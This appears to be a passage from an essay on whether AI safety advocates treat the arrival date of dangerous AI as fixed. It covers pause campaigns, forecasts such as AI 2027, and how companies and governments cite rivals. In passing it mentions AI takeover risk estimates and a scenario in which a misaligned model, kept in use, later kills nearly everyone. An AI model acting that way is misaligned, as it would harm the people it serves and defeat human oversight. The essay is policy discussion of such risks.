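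The employees' petition of July 2026 suggests that she was at least partly right about the researchers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed by 28 July, using LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company. These are small minorities, and they asked only for the ability to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

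Grace's most useful reply is that anyone who says "if we slow down, China will win" is using "we" to plan on behalf of the United States. If only China is stopping the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose a joint slowdown and expect the Americans to accept. Advocates could try telling people in China this. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back, much as Americans would have.

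She lists ten reasons, and none is that nobody could delay AI. The closest is that slowing AI is futile because people would "probably just die a few years later", which still assumes that slowing it would gain a few years. Several are pessimistic, including the worry that regulators know too little about AI to regulate it well. Others are that a delay would do harm, for example because advanced AI would protect people from other dangers. People who believed a delay was impossible would not need to argue that it was harmful.

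Grace did notice some habits of thought closer to fatalism. People often seemed to think of technology as a path that the world has to follow. She also suspected, though she allowed that this might be unfair, that they treated every force as either zero or unlimited, seeing no value in a regulation that would not stop every dangerous project, or in a delay to AI that would not last forever. Someone who reasons like this can know that T_c is movable and still plan as if it were fixed.

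### How opinion changed

Yudkowsky's writing was the bleakest of the period. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and he suggested that people work towards dying with more dignity. He was predicting what people would do, although the prediction sounds fatalistic. Two months later, in *AGI ruin*, he accepted that joint restraint would at least delay the danger.

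Less than a year later, in March 2023, he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He would have had no reason to ask for one if he thought the timeline was fixed.

Two technical expectations had also made a pause look hopeless in the years before ChatGPT. One was that dangerous AI wouldn't need much computing power, which would leave governments with nothing easy to restrict. The other was that AI would go from weak to superhuman within days or weeks, too fast for the public to see the danger coming. Both expectations now look doubtful. Frontier models need enormous data centres, and people have been talking to fairly capable AI systems for four years.

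According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks the traditional strategy is to support a global pause while preparing for the likely case that there won't be one. That is a sensible mix of pessimism and planning. But Grace's account suggests that before 2023 advocates did much more to prepare for a world without a pause than to support one.

Some people had already argued for delay. In November 2022 Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen urged more people in the field to work on buying time instead of doing technical research. Larsen is now one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project who design compute caps.

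MIRI changed course most sharply. It had focused on technical alignment research for most of its history, but in January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would come first. It no longer expected the research to succeed in time, and politicians and the public had proved more willing to listen than it had thought. It has since drafted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work.

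Other people who worried about AI continued to oppose a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that governments were unlikely ever to achieve a worldwide pause, and that it would do more harm than good if they did. She thought the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. She also cited Matthew Barnett, who had written about the possibility of an indefinite pause. People who fear an indefinite pause believe T_c can move a very long way.

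### Whether a campaigner needs a date

In April 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that advocates spend far too much time on forecasts. She wants governments to pause frontier AI until it is safe to continue, whether the danger is two years away or ten. She recommends choosing work that is worth doing across a wide range of timelines.

She had also seen people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for quicker ones, which were usually worse. They behaved as if nothing counted after the median date in someone's forecast. But if there is a 50% chance of dangerous AI before 2029, a project that peaks that year keeps half its value, so it is still better than a quick project that would achieve a third as much.

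Elmore cares about the date mainly as something to change, which is the opposite of fatalism. She may go too far, because campaigners can also use forecasts to plan. If the important decisions will come before January 2029, the present US administration will make them, and a campaign with only Democratic allies would struggle to influence them. A forecast can also help a group with a fixed budget decide whether to spend it this year or build up slowly.

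A debate between two forecasters gives her some support. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, the company that compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, puts it at about 20%. His middle estimate for the full automation of work is 2040. But they agreed that the world needs a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

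Other people have treated a forecast as a reason to act. In 2023 activists complained that almost no prominent researcher would publicly call for a halt, and singled out Paul Christiano for his silence. Christiano had led alignment at OpenAI and helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he argued in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his condition for ending the pause as security and alignment that are ready for what comes next.

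Christiano wants the pause early partly because of weak security. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance, with present security, that the model or the methods for making it would leak or be stolen. The company would then give up a lot by continuing to wait, even if its own models were getting out of control. So a company that plans to stop at the last moment has to fix its security well before then.

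By the autumn of 2026 some advocates were arguing about the danger of over-regulation. Grace wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that worrying about it was the sophisticated position among people she knew. She thinks stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too little, and that a badly designed rule would most likely slow AI unintentionally, which she wouldn't mind. Over four years her complaint had changed from people ignoring the option of a slowdown to people being too afraid of overdoing it.

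### What forecasters assume

The assumptions in AI forecasts are a fair test of whether safety advocates treat timelines as fate, because a forecaster who thought nobody could slow AI down would not need to assume that nobody will.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the field's most influential forecasts. She used comparisons with the human brain, among other methods, to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. She set aside events that would halt research. Leaving them out made the problem manageable, because a treaty is harder to predict than the trend in chip prices.

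*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, has two endings, which depend on whether a committee of company leaders and government officials keeps using a model that shows signs of misalignment. AI later kills nearly everyone if they keep using it, but people survive if they slow down and replace it with safer models. The slowdown lasts only months and superintelligence still arrives soon afterwards, but the two endings make sense only if people can affect what happens.

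The same group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 treats the date even more clearly as something people can change. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", then urge one in the next paragraph. The people best known for predicting short timelines are also among those working hardest to lengthen them.

Christiano also thought the risk depended on companies' decisions, which a fatalist would deny. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, allowing for the chance that companies would take precautions that significantly slowed them down. If they went ahead at full speed without such precautions, he thought the risk would be significantly more than 10%.

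Still, such forecasts can encourage fatalism in readers. The methods Lifland and colleagues list all extend technical trends, such as how much AI speeds up engineers or what share of research tasks it can do. Readers have to estimate the effect of politics themselves to get an overall forecast. The group gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. If this estimate also assumes no deliberate slowdown, a reader who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent that arrival would lower the overall chance to 28–52%.

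### Whether the condition survives retelling

The forecasters' own post begins to drop the condition about a deliberate slowdown. Its title says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All" and omits the condition. In the text, the main forecast is in bold, and the condition comes after it in brackets and ordinary type. The sentence about TED-AI that follows doesn't repeat it.

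Other people's summaries vary in whether they state the condition that AI development doesn't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", and added that they might not. Patel's introduction to the Christiano interview gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "absent any slowing down", but the episode's title omits the condition and says that AIs that can overthrow the government could be 12 months away. Patel also left it out when introducing the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, writing that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

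In these few cases, the condition usually appears in the text but not in the headline, which far more people read. Someone who read only the titles would conclude that experts had predicted the date of the intelligence explosion the way astronomers predict an eclipse, and might well accuse them of fatalism. Forecasters could make this misreading less likely by putting two numbers in the title, one for a world that slows AI down and one for a world that doesn't.

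### Whether short forecasts speed up the race

A forecast can also change the date it predicts. An investor who hears that superintelligence is three years away, but not that it might kill everyone, may put money into AI companies at once. The companies then buy more chips, and superintelligence arrives sooner.

Yudkowsky had been trying to warn people about AGI, but Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up its development. Altman said Yudkowsky's writing had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's alignment team, published a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund based on this view, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the following year.

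A forecast can also frighten people into slowing down. Amodei cited AI's recent acceleration as one of his two reasons for asking for a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and a widely read forecast attracts enough money to speed up progress by 10%. T_c then comes about three months earlier. The forecast will still postpone T_c on average if it also raises the chance of a three-year delay by more than about nine percentage points.

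Nobody has measured either effect. For forecasts that name 2027, the effect on investors is probably small by now, because new money takes a year or two to produce better models. Companies and governments can react much faster. If a company hears that its rival may have a superhuman AI researcher next summer, it can move chips from safety research to capabilities research within a week.

Vice President JD Vance's response to *AI 2027* shows how a forecast can feed a race even among people who understand it. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When his interviewer asked whether the United States might pause if AI got out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. *AI 2027* described a race in order to warn against it, but Vance took the race as a reason to be unsure about pausing.

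A date alone gives investors and generals a reason to hurry, so advocates who publish a short forecast should include a plan that readers could carry out. The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction. *AI 2027* included a slowdown ending but did not recommend it, and the project has since published Plan A, which it does recommend.

### The critics of inevitability

Outside critics are right to point to the record of confident predictions. For a 2018 article, the political scientist Dave Karpf read 25 years of the technology magazine *WIRED* and found that it always described the future as about to arrive. Many of the people promising that future were also selling it. An investor in a new technology benefits if everyone else believes that resistance is pointless, whether or not it is.

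Some critics go further and say AI companies talk about danger as a sales tactic. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several versions of this suspicion. Companies might hope that customers will assume a dangerous product is also a powerful one, that talk of extinction will distract from present harms, or that regulators will ban everyone except a few large firms. He answers that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

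Alexander's evidence of sincerity is convincing, but it doesn't settle the complaint about inevitability. An executive can honestly fear AI and also find it convenient to believe that somebody will build it whatever he does, because that belief lets him keep building it. The critics' suspicion also fits company leaders much better than it fits Elmore or MIRI, who have nothing to sell and want the work to stop.

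### Companies and governments that point to a rival

Safety advocates can therefore make the same charge against companies and governments. The claim that somebody else will build it anyway is now easier to find there than among people who campaign about AI risk. Vance and Amodei have both given it as a reason to doubt a pause.

Such statements aren't fatalism in the strict sense either. When Amodei calls a pause "infeasible", he is mainly predicting what other people will do, and he doubts that Anthropic's rivals would stop. He does think Anthropic could. In the same passage, which Lifland quotes, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

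Amodei takes the industry's pace as given when he describes Anthropic's postponed training run. Krym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, which is the right comparison for a company working out how far a delay will set it back against competitors. Lifland instead estimated how much the pause would delay the arrival of dangerous AI, and got two or three days.

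The people closest to the technology sometimes talk about the AI race as if they were outside observers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as doubting that any company can keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major advance. Vitalik says a newcomer who learns that people sincerely believe this and are still going at full speed would naturally ask whether they have joined a death cult.

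AI companies have a reason to treat the deadline as fixed, since a company that stops alone may only hand its lead to a competitor. But the more power someone has over the date, the less accurate it is to treat it as fixed, and the governments of the United States and China have the least justification for doing so. Each can truthfully say that the date depends on the other, which means that both can influence it.
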